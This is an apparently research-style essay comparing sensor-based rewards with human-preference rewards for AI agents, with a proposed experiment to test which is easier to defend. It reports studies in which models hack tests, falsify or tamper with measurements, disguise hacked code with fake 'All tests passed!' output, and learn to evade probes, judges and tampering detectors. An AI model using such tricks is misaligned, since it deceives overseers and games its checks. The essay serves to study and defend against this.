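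The computer that checks the codes also needs protection. Engineers often build such systems in layers, with the lower layers checking the software above them. Rowe's *Confining Adversary Actions via Measurement* formally justifies checking from the bottom up, the idea behind the "trusted boot" process that many computers run when they start. A corrupt layer can approve corrupt software above it. Checking that layer first leaves an attacker with harder options, such as corrupting it after its own check or getting in beneath the lowest layer. But if a greenhouse computer runs for months without restarting, a check that happens only at start-up leaves an attacker plenty of time to corrupt a layer that has already been checked.

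Random audits help against an agent that behaves well only when it expects an inspection. If the controller falsifies the reading on a share s of nights and the grower inspects k nights at random, the chance that she misses every false reading is (1 − s)ᵏ. If it falsifies half of all readings, ten audits reduce that chance to about one in a thousand. If it falsifies one in a hundred, ten audits will miss them all 90% of the time, and she would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching one. A controller that falsifies readings this rarely also gains little, since each false reading adds at most 1 to its reward, but the risk still matters where a single false reading could cause a disaster.

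A developer can audit preferences too, by having more careful raters judge a random sample of answers. This audit catches only the mistakes that the careful raters don't also make.

The best instrument is one that the agent can affect only by changing the quantity itself. The researchers who drove Volkswagen's cars with their own gas analysers came close to having one. The grower could use a battery-powered thermometer that she carries in and reads by eye.

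### Water in a tank

A conservation law can reveal a false reading even when the defender has no true reading of the same quantity. Suppose the grower waters her plants from a tank. One meter measures the water flowing in, another measures the water flowing out to the plants, and a gauge shows the level. In any hour, with everything in litres,

change in level = inflow − outflow

She rewards the controller for the outflow reading, so it gets more reward by making that reading too high. In the table, the true inflow is 50 litres and the true outflow is 30.

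| False readings | Inflow reading | Outflow reading | Change in level, from the gauge | Inflow minus outflow | Do they balance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Outflow | 50 | 40 | 20 | 10 | No |
| Outflow and level | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Outflow and inflow | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 | Yes |

One false reading breaks the balance. Two false readings that agree with each other restore it, and the grower sees nothing wrong.

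If she protects the inflow meter so that the controller can't falsify it, she rules out the last row but not the one above it. If she protects the level gauge as well, the controller can't falsify the outflow reading either, because the protected readings are 50 and 20 and any outflow reading other than 30 breaks the balance. Protecting any two of the three instruments has the same effect.

If the water readings don't balance, something is wrong, but the cause could be a leak rather than falsification. Checking the balance also doesn't detect the target gap. If the controller sends the water down a drain beyond the outflow meter, all the readings are accurate and they balance, but the plants dry out.

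### The general result

The tank is a small case of a result from state estimation, in which engineers work out the condition of a system from many linked readings. Put the readings in a list z and the unknown quantities in a list x. If each reading is a weighted sum of the quantities, a matrix H of those weights connects them:

z = Hx

In the tank, x contains the inflow and the outflow, and the rows of H give the inflow, the outflow and the difference between them. Now let someone add a list of errors a to the readings. No consistency check will detect the errors if a = Hc for some list c, because then

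z + a = Hx + Hc = H(x + c)

Working sensors would give these same readings if the true quantities were x + c. In the third row of the table, c adds nothing to the inflow and 10 to the outflow. Since the readings could all be true, no analysis of them can show that they are false.

The matching result for protected sensors follows from the same equation. Protection forces the errors on those sensors to be zero, so if H_P contains only their rows, an undetectable falsification must satisfy

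H_P c = 0

If the protected readings are enough to calculate every quantity in x, the only solution is c = 0, which changes nothing. If they are not enough, some nonzero c also solves the equation, and an agent that can reach all the exposed sensors can falsify their readings consistently. The defender therefore needs at least as many protected sensors as there are unknown quantities, and none of those sensors may merely repeat what the others show. At a site with 100 sensors and 40 unknown quantities, protecting 40 well-chosen sensors is enough, but protecting only 39 always leaves some consistent falsification possible.

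This gives a guarantee that doesn't weaken as the agent becomes more capable, because no agent can solve an equation that has no solution. A more capable agent might still find a way into the protected sensors. Adding exposed sensors gives no such guarantee and only increases the number of readings the agent has to falsify together.

The proof assumes exact readings and a system that obeys the equations. Real meters have errors, so the grower has to tolerate small discrepancies. If she allows 2 litres an hour, the controller can overstate the outflow by almost 48 litres a day without triggering an alarm. She can catch this by also checking the balance over the whole day. Random errors that are independent from hour to hour partly cancel, so over 24 hours they would add up to only about 10 litres. A meter with a steady calibration error would need a separate correction.

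Preferences have no equally strong rule. Someone who prefers report A to B, and B to C, should also prefer A to C, but honest raters sometimes break this rule, and raters can follow it even when they have been misled. The equivalent of a protected sensor would be a rater no report could mislead, and nobody knows how to certify such a rater.

### Learning to spot tampering

Many tasks have several measurements but no equation that connects them. In 2023, Roger and colleagues used four benchmark datasets to test whether language models could learn to detect tampering in such cases. Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes all show success when the outcome was bad. Detection methods can use the measurements from both parts, but they aren't given the true outcomes for the untrusted part. The researchers first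 trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn that model into a detector.

They score a detector by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table uses the same kind of score for how well the models predicted individual measurements, but describes the detection results in words.

| Dataset | Measurements | Predicting each measurement | Detecting tampering |
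| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programs that may remove a diamond from a vault | Three printed properties of the vault | 0.97 | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank, the transaction records | 0.92 | The best method beat the simple ones but was far from perfect |
| Rewritten texts | Three questions about each text | 0.84 | The best method did better than the simple ones |
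| Short functions, right or wrong | Five to ten tests for each | 0.77 | No method improved on the simple ones |

The paper gives contradictory accounts of the diamond results. According to one passage, the four methods came close to a detector trained on the true answers, but according to another, none of them did. In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the "true" answers, so a model again determined what counted as true.

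The most successful method on the stories uses failed tampering. If one camera shows a diamond and another shows an empty stand, something has probably interfered with one of them. The researchers trained a detector to tell cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases, then used it on cases where all the measurements agreed. In the tank, the detector would learn from cases where the controller falsified one reading, then be used to recognise cases where it falsified both so that they agreed.

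The method needs clumsy attempts at tampering to learn from. It also works only if conflicting measurements are a sign of tampering. In the functions dataset they aren't, because a function with an honest mistake can pass four tests and fail the fifth. Roger and colleagues suggest that this may be why their methods failed there, though they aren't sure. The method also can't tell whether the AI protected the measurements from an outside attacker or the attacker succeeded.

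They think detection would be most useful for tasks whose failures are concrete and show up soon. In their example, an AI running a power plant might hack the electricity meters, or buy electricity and resell it as if the plant had generated it. Several cheap measurements could expose both. They don't expect detection to be as useful for AI alignment research if people can recognise a finished solution but can't judge the steps towards one.

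Roger and colleagues used fixed sets of examples in these experiments, so no agent was trying to avoid detection. They listed training against the detectors as future work.

### Monitors in training

Several later studies have done this. According to Wong and colleagues, Gupta and Jenner found in 2025 that when a probe of a model's activations supplies most of the reward, the model can learn to change those activations so that the probe no longer works. Wong and colleagues asked whether the same happens when a monitor only adds a penalty to otherwise ordinary training.

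In their coding environment, the model earns a reward of 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 for passing the tests, and it can cheat by overwriting the function that runs the tests. They used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and repeated each experiment ten times. Most runs still ended in reward hacking when the monitor was a probe, and also when it was a much larger language model acting as a judge.

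The researchers then built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, leaving 90% or 70% correct. These suppressed hacking at least as well as the real monitors, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. The model could learn where a real monitor tended to go wrong, but it couldn't predict the artificial monitors' mistakes because they were random.

A short calculation shows what a monitor has to achieve. Let the penalty for a flagged answer be 3, and suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 35% of the time. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time,

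hacking earns 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

On these figures, honest work yields more reward than hacking only while the monitor's accuracy stays above about 82%. A monitor that starts at 90% and gets worse as the model adapts can therefore stop deterring hacking partway through training.

The model had learned to make its hacked answers look legitimate. The share of hacked answers with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with the judge, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. Some printed "All tests passed!" However, each trick on its own was only very weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, so no single one explains much of the judge's failure.

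The tricks also worked on judges that were not used in training. In three of the runs, the original judge's accuracy dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three other language models dropped by 30% to 34%. A panel of four such judges would therefore not be equivalent to four independent sensors, because the same tricks could fool them all.

Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges lost less accuracy. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them stopped the model from learning to disguise its activations from the probe, although it could still exploit the probe's existing mistakes. Even without a monitor, using easier problems cut the share of runs that ended in hacking from 100% to 60%. Heavier penalties suppressed hacking but increased the incentive to evade the monitor, and under one harsh setting, 40% of runs ended with the model giving almost only wrong answers.

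The improved designs had mixed results in two other environments. In the medical environment, an improved judge reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. In the short-biography environment, an improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts to earn credit for detail, but an improved probe made only a small difference. The paper states in its closing discussion that no method fully removed reward hacking without hurting performance, which seems to conflict with the medical result. All of these results come from one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers, in environments where the researchers knew which answers were hacks.

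These findings blur the line between measurements and preferences. A monitor that reads an answer and gives a verdict judges behaviour, so a developer who uses one to guard a set of tests reintroduces some of the weaknesses of preferences. The artificial monitors were more like a noisy thermometer, which is often wrong but not in a way an agent can exploit. An unshielded thermometer near a lamp is more like the real monitors, because the agent can learn when it will be wrong.

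### The two kinds of objective compared

| | Human preferences | A physical quantity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground truth | What people would judge if they understood everything, which nobody can observe and which may not always exist | A temperature or a volume, which exists whether or not anyone measures it |
| Channels open to the agent | Anything that affects an opinion, as well as the software that records it | Whatever affects the sensor, the wiring, the software and the staff, most of which engineers can list for a given agent |
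| Measuring again | More raters, or more time, with the risk that they share the mistake | A different instrument based on a different physical effect |
| Cost of an attack | Often just different wording in an answer that the agent has to give anyway | Access, equipment or energy, unless the agent can edit the stored reading |
| Repair | New judgements and a retrained reward model, which will have weak spots of its own | A shield, a new sensor or a recalibration, which usually closes that route |

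The table describes typical cases, and the entry about channels is the least certain. The designers of the evolved oscillator could not have listed the radio waves from nearby computers, because they didn't know the waves mattered. The advantage of physical quantities also shrinks as an agent gains access. For a controller that operates lamps and valves, the columns differ in how much effort tampering takes, but an agent with full control of the server can change a recorded temperature with one command.

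### Where the chain ends

Critics reply that every measurement chain ends in software and people. Protecting the sensors in the tank helps only if the balance check, the reward function and the memory that holds the result are protected too. Somebody also has to decide what to do when the balance check fails. If the controller sends the grower a convincing note about a faulty level gauge, and she recalibrates the gauge to match, the controller has altered the gauge's readings by influencing her opinion.

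Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that every measure decays once people or machines optimise for it, partly because the organisations that run the tests face the same pressures as those that take them. It recommends evaluators with different incentives, and expiry dates that force someone to revalidate each test. Its evidence for decay comes mostly from AI benchmarks, whose questions leaked into training data. The argument doesn't apply to the melting point of ice, which optimisation can't change, but it does apply to the people who decide how often to calibrate a thermometer and which readings to discard.

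A reward model learns from many thousands of human judgements, each about something the agent or a similar model produced. A thermostat needs a technician only about once a year, to check its readings against ice water. An agent has far fewer chances to influence the technician's judgement, though each success has a larger effect because one bad calibration distorts every reading until the next calibration.

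The other reply is that someone must choose the quantity, and that choice is itself a human preference. This is true, but the designers can make it before the agent has had any chance to persuade them. They lose some of that advantage if they ask the agent for advice, or if users' feedback keeps adjusting the reward, as in Silver and Sutton's two-level design. And if they never revisit the choice, a mistake in it will go uncorrected.

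Issues in Science and Technology proposes several measures that constrain one another, so that no single number has to represent everything people want. The three instruments on the tank also constrain one another, but an equation relates their readings, so if the outflow meter and the level gauge conflict, one of them is wrong or the tank has a leak. No such equation relates safety to fairness. If an AI system scores well on one and badly on the other, both scores may be correct, and somebody has to decide which matters more.

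## Which experiments could show that one boundary is more defensible?

Most evidence about reward hacking comes from studies of a single kind of reward. Coding agents exploited flaws in tests and language models exploited flaws in reward models, but the agents, the tasks and the amount of training all differed, so comparing these results can't show how much the kind of reward mattered. A direct test would give the same agent the same task and change only the source of its reward.

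The test must be able to refute each of the three candidate answers. If grounding eliminates reward hacking, an agent rewarded by a sensor should show almost no measurement or target gap, however hard it optimises. One exploit that other researchers can reproduce would refute this. If grounding only moves the problem, a capable agent should fool a sensor about as quickly and as badly as it fools human raters. If grounding moves the problem somewhere easier to defend, fooling the sensor should take clearly more effort than fooling human raters, even for more capable agents.

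The researchers would have to define "easier to defend" before they start, because the phrase is vague enough to fit almost any result. They might require the first exploit of a sensor to take at least ten times as many attempts as the first exploit of a reward model. Ulurmak and Kurban make a related recommendation, that safety evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance and keep the model version constant.

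### One task, three rewards

A greenhouse is too slow for this, because it offers only one night a day. Researchers could instead build chambers the size of a shoebox, each with a heater, a fan, a lamp, a water valve and a damp felt pad in place of soil. A language model would control a chamber for ten minutes, try to keep the air above the pad at 21 °C, and then write a short report. Fifty chambers running day and night would allow 7,200 attempts a day. (These numbers, like the others in this design, are invented.)

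All the agents start from the same model and control the same devices. The experiment has three arms, or groups, which differ only in the reward:

- **Preference arm:** Raters compare pairs of attempts, and a reward model learns from their choices. They see a video of the chamber, the agent's report and the reading from one thermometer.
- **Single-sensor arm:** The reward depends only on the reading from that thermometer.
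- **Cross-checked arm:** The reward depends on three sensors that work on different physical principles and hang in different places. If they disagree by more than a degree, the agent gets nothing.

The raters see the thermometer because a grower would too. This makes the result hard to predict. A rater might notice in the video that the lamp is shining on the thermometer, which the thermometer can't detect, but might also believe a report that explains the lamp away. Each arm should also get the same budget for its defences. Otherwise, a comparison between three good sensors and a few hurried raters would mostly reflect the difference in spending.

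The task needs two versions to distinguish the two failures. In the first, only the air temperature matters, so an accurate thermometer leaves no target gap. In the second, the pad must also stay damp, but an agent rewarded only for temperature can let it dry out.

The researchers judge the outcomes with a sealed, battery-powered logger in each chamber, which has a shielded temperature probe above the pad and a scale beneath it. The logger has no network connection, the agent can't move it, and nobody reads it until training is over. If the researchers used its readings during training to decide which agents to keep or when to stop, they would be selecting for agents that happened to distort its readings.

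### Matching the optimisation

Agents may learn different amounts even if each gets 5,000 attempts. An agent learns more slowly from a noisy reward, so the preference arm might look safe only because its agents have learned less. The researchers should also compare agents that have moved equally far from the starting model, as Gao and colleagues did when they plotted scores against KL divergence.

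*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) offers another way to measure this distance. It compares how often two agents end up in each situation and what they do there, as well as how they choose at each step. Including situations matters in the chambers because a single decision to leave the lamp on can keep the sensor warm for the rest of the attempt. The paper uses the distance as a penalty during training and reports that it prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty, but the researchers here would only need to measure it.

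The three arms also need a common scale for their rewards. The researchers could record 200 attempts by people and untrained agents, then express each score as the percentage of those attempts that it beats. Suppose an attempt beats 95% of them on the training reward but only 10% on the logger's temperature. That drop of 85 points is its measurement gap. If it beats 4% when the researchers also consider how damp the pad was, the further drop of 6 points is its target gap.

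In the preference arm, the quantity being measured is what people would judge if they understood the attempt, so the logger's temperature can't serve as the true reading. After training, a second panel of raters could study the logger's record without time pressure and judge the attempt themselves. Their verdicts would only approximate the true reading, so the measurement gap will be less certain in this arm than in the other two.

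### What to measure

The researchers would plot both gaps as optimisation increases, and would also record four other things.

Effort to first exploit is the number of attempts an agent makes before it first earns a high reward from a false reading. Agents that never do so should count as "more than 5,000 attempts", because leaving them out would make the boundary look weaker than it is.

Severity is the value lost in attempts that involve an exploit. Under Laidlaw's definition, optimising a reward is hacking if the reward tracked the true objective under some reference behaviour, but optimising it produces worse results than that behaviour did. We can turn this into a cutoff by using the starting model as the reference, so that an exploit is severe if the trained agent does worse than the starting model.

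The detection rate is the share of logged exploits that each arm's defenders catch with their ordinary checks. If the logger records 40 kinds of exploit and the defenders catch 30, the detection rate is 75%.

The last measure is the number of new exploits found after each repair. The defenders fix the exploits they have found, the researchers retrain from the same starting model, and both steps are repeated. The defenders can't use the logger to make repairs, because its information would then shape the next round of training. If four repairs to the thermometer are followed by 5, 3, 1 and 0 new exploits, its attack surface is probably small, whereas counts of 5, 6, 4 and 5 for the reward model would suggest that the defenders may never fix all its exploits.

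| Measure | If grounding eliminates hacking | If grounding only moves it | If the new boundary is easier to defend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement gap with one sensor | Near zero throughout | Grows about as much as in the preference arm | Grows later or less than in the preference arm |
| Measurement gap with cross-checked sensors | Near zero throughout | Grows later, then catches up | Smaller than with one sensor |
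| Target gap when the pad can dry out | Near zero | Not specified | Remains, and may exceed the preference arm's |
| New exploits after repairs | None | Keep appearing in every arm | Become rare in the sensor arms |
| More capable starting models | Still near zero | All arms become equally easy to fool | The sensor arms keep their advantage |

The last row requires repeating the study with several starting models. Suppose that fooling one sensor takes ten times as many attempts as fooling the reward model for the weakest agent, four times as many for the next and 1.5 times as many for the strongest. The sensor would be easier to defend than the reward model against weak agents, but its shrinking advantage would favour the view that grounding only moves the problem. A steady ratio of about ten would favour the other view.

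Researchers should also record where each exploit enters the measurement chain, since better thermometers wouldn't help against agents that edit the stored readings.

### Counting exploits nobody has found

Training agents reveals only the exploits those agents happen to find, but the case against preferences depends on the larger claim that the attack surface is open-ended. Ecologists deal with a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second.

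Two teams of attackers could do the same with exploits. Suppose one team finds 12 ways to fool a thermometer and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The second team has rediscovered two-thirds of the first team's exploits. If it also found two-thirds of all the exploits there are, the total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together the teams have found 14 of them. If the teams share only one exploit, the estimate is 12 × 10 / 1 = 120, of which they have found just 21. These counts are invented. The second estimate is very rough, since one more shared exploit would halve it.

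The method assumes that every exploit is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. If both teams tend to miss the same exploits, the estimate will be too low. For example, suppose there are 100 exploits. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 10 obvious ones, and a 5% chance of finding each of 90 obscure ones. On average each team finds 12.5 exploits, with about 6.6 in common, so the estimate is about 24. Both teams might also have missed the evolved oscillator's use of radio waves from nearby computers, and the overlap between their findings would not have revealed it.

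The opposite bias is possible too. If one team studies the lamps while the other studies the server, their findings will overlap little even when few exploits exist, so both teams should be free to search everywhere.

Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many bugs remain in a program or document. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions that allow for some bugs being easier to find than others, for testers differing in ability, or for both. These versions need more than two searches. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment and Defect Data* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates, so the two-team example shows how the method works but would be a poor study.

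A single estimate can't show that a surface is open-ended, so the teams would have to keep searching while the researchers updated their estimates. If the estimate for the thermometer stayed near 15 after 10, 20 and 40 hours while the estimate for the reward model rose from 120 to 300 and then 900, the difference would be hard to dismiss. The estimates would still depend on what counts as one exploit, because a confident tone could be a single exploit or a thousand different phrasings. A workable rule is to count two exploits as one if a single repair stops both.

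A related method estimates the chance that the next exploit will be of a new kind. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, divide the number of defects that testers reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If 6 kinds of hack have each appeared only once among 200 successful hacks, the chance that the next hack is of a new kind is about 6/200, or 3%.

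Their upper bound holds only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of samples. They also argue that bugs hidden behind another bug can't affect more users than the bug in front, since users have to get past that one first. This reasoning doesn't carry over to an agent in training. Users don't look for bugs, but training can make a rare exploit common once a repair closes the one the agent used most.

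### What a clean record allows

Suppose 300 independent runs of the single-sensor arm produce no hacks. As with the grower's 300 random audits, this rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not rates below that. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* gives the exact upper limit for a clinical trial of n patients with no adverse events:

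upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 this is 0.99%, and a common shortcut, 3/n, gives 1%. At 1%, an agent that makes a million attempts could hack its reward ten thousand times.

The runs have to be independent, and 300 attempts by one trained agent are not, because an agent that never discovered the lamp will leave it alone in every attempt. To test a claim about what training produces, each whole training run has to count as one observation. With 20 clean training runs, the upper limit is 14%. At 5,000 attempts each, 300 training runs would occupy all fifty chambers for about seven months for just one arm with one starting model.

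A clean record also means little if the attackers were unskilled. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a failed attack should raise our confidence that a system is safe. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failure multiplies the odds of safety by nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, even five failures improve the odds by less than that. The researchers could check their attackers by first giving them a thermometer with an obvious weakness. If a team can't fool that one, its failure to fool the shielded one is little evidence that the shielded one is secure.

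### Rewards stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a simulated world built at DeepMind, is the closest existing platform to the chambers. An agent collects apples in a 3D space and receives its reward through two blocks, with the distance between them representing the reward's value. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks, which changes the reward it reads. The simulator separately tracks the true reward and uses it only for evaluation. The difference between the value written to the blocks and the value read from them therefore directly measures tampering.

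Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained several agents in this world. In the main task, small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
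| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, with no blocks in between | 6% | 14.8 |

The fourth row is decoupled approval, the method the paper proposes. At each step the agent takes one action and asks for approval of another, which it draws independently from the same policy. Suppose pushing a block adds 100 to any feedback the agent receives. Ordinary training credits the extra 100 to pushing the block, so the agent learns to push it. Decoupled approval credits it to whichever action the agent asked about, which on average doesn't favour pushing. The argument requires the tampering to add the same amount whichever action the agent asked about, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that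 many realistic kinds of tampering don't work like this.

The agents that learned from approval tampered far less than the agent that learned from the reading, but this doesn't show that preferences are more defensible than measurements. The approval came from a network already trained on the true reward, so it had none of the weaknesses of a rater or of a reward model trained on human choices. These agents also considered only the immediate approval for each action, while the agent rewarded by the reading planned ahead. Both kinds of feedback passed through the same movable blocks, so the experiment compared ways of learning across one boundary, while the three-arm study would compare different boundaries. That study would also need cross-checked sensors, which REALab could support but these main experiments didn't include, and a target gap, which REALab rules out by assuming that the feedback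 written to the blocks is accurate.

REALab's results can still inform the design of the chambers. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to shuffle between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. This is a good reason to keep the logger sealed. The agent trained on the true reward disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, although it gained nothing from doing so, so the chambers need a baseline for accidental false readings. Agents never discovered tampering if the blocks were too far from the apples. The distance between lamp and thermometer could affect the result in the same way, so the researchers should try several distances.

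### Planted hacks and cheap detectors

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, made hacking easy to count by planting opportunities for it. They had language models play text games such as Wordle and Battleship with access to a folder of files. Some folders contained the hidden answer or source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, the folder let a model read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. The software recorded a hack whenever a model used one of these openings, so no person or AI judge had to interpret its behaviour.

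Twelve models played 21 games, and their average hack rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates also varied widely between hacks. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of its sequences of games but opened the hidden answer in only 10%. Roth and colleagues accept that some of these actions may be innocent, because a model can open a file out of curiosity.

This design doesn't compare rewards, because the researchers tested finished models instead of training models on different signals. It also counts only the hacks that its designers planted, so it can't show how many others exist. In the three-arm study, planted hacks could help estimate that number. If the researchers hide 20 weaknesses in the chambers and a team finds 15, it has probably found about three-quarters of the accidental weaknesses of similar difficulty. The estimate doesn't cover weaknesses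 that both the researchers and the team overlook, because the planted set won't include any like them.

A study with hundreds of thousands of attempts also needs a cheap way to find the suspicious ones. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network on a laptop to recognise hacking in transcripts of agents doing command-line tasks. It caught 83% of the hacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest transcripts. On the 442 transcripts that they also gave to GPT-5.4, the network caught 91% of the hacks and GPT-5.4 caught 71%. They estimate, but did not measure, that the network costs about ten thousand times less per transcript.

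The network depended heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed that text, the network caught only 9% of hacks, and a version trained without the text caught 23%. A record of lamp and heater settings also contains no reasoning, so if the agents in the study's sensor arms write little, such a detector may work much worse on them than on agents that explain themselves. Using it to compare the arms could make the sensors look safer than they are.

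False alarms would be a problem even at the better rate. If 1% of 10,000 attempts are hacks, the detector catches 83 of the 100 hacks but also flags 495 honest attempts, so only about one flag in seven is correct. Belenky and colleagues didn't compare sources of reward, and no agent in their study trained against the detector. No agent trained against the detector in Roger and colleagues' measurement-tampering benchmarks either.

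### The logger is a measurement too

One objection to the three-arm study is that it judges one measurement by another. The logger doesn't have to be perfect, because an error that affects every arm equally will mostly cancel when the researchers compare the arms. But an error that affects some arms more than others would bias the comparison. For example, if the lamp slightly warms the logger as well as the thermometer, the logger's readings will understate the measurement gap in the arms where agents learn to use the lamp.

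Before training starts, the researchers can test for this by running every device at full power, measuring the air with a different kind of instrument, and seeing how much the logger's reading changes. They have no equivalent test for the second panel of raters, so mistakes that both groups of raters share could hide some of the measurement gap in the preference arm.

Undetected hacks can't be counted, but the logger can reveal a hack without anyone recognising the method. If the thermometer shows 21 degrees and the logger shows 15, the researchers know that something made the readings differ, even if they never work out what. The logger's own noise can still hide small errors. When a treatment is reported to have had no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Likewise, if the logger reveals only 80% of hacks, the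 upper limit on the hack rate after 300 clean runs rises from 0.99% to about 1.24%.

### Easier tasks and weaker agents

Physical targets might also look safe because the tasks that have them are easier. Roth and colleagues found that making games harder led to more hacking for most of the models and games they tried. For example, they made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses and the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks. An agent that can easily heat the air has little reason to try the lamp. Comparing a thermostat with an essay-writing assistant therefore wouldn't separate the effect of the reward type from the effect of task difficulty.

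Using the same task in every arm removes this confusion but limits what the study can show. A thermometer can measure whether air stays at 21 degrees, so the results would show whether sensor readings are a better basis than human judgment for scoring such tasks, but would not apply to tasks for which no sensor exists. The researchers could at least vary the difficulty by cooling the room until the heaters can barely keep the chambers at 21 degrees. If the sensor arms lose their advantage in a cold room, that advantage depended partly on the task being easy.

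The hardest objection to answer is that experiments on agents weak enough to study safely may reveal little about stronger ones. Kumar and colleagues accept this limit for REALab, calling it a "valid but incomplete unit test". If a method fails there, nobody should trust it in the real world, but a method that passes may still fail elsewhere. The same would be true of the chambers. A stronger agent might also work out that it is in an experiment and leave the thermometer alone until it runs a real greenhouse.

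Skilled people can partly stand in for stronger agents. The researchers could give a team the wiring diagrams and source code, then allow it a month to try to fool the sensors using only the devices and network access an agent would have. If the team fails, that is some evidence that agents no more capable than the team would also fail, provided they get no more attempts than it had.
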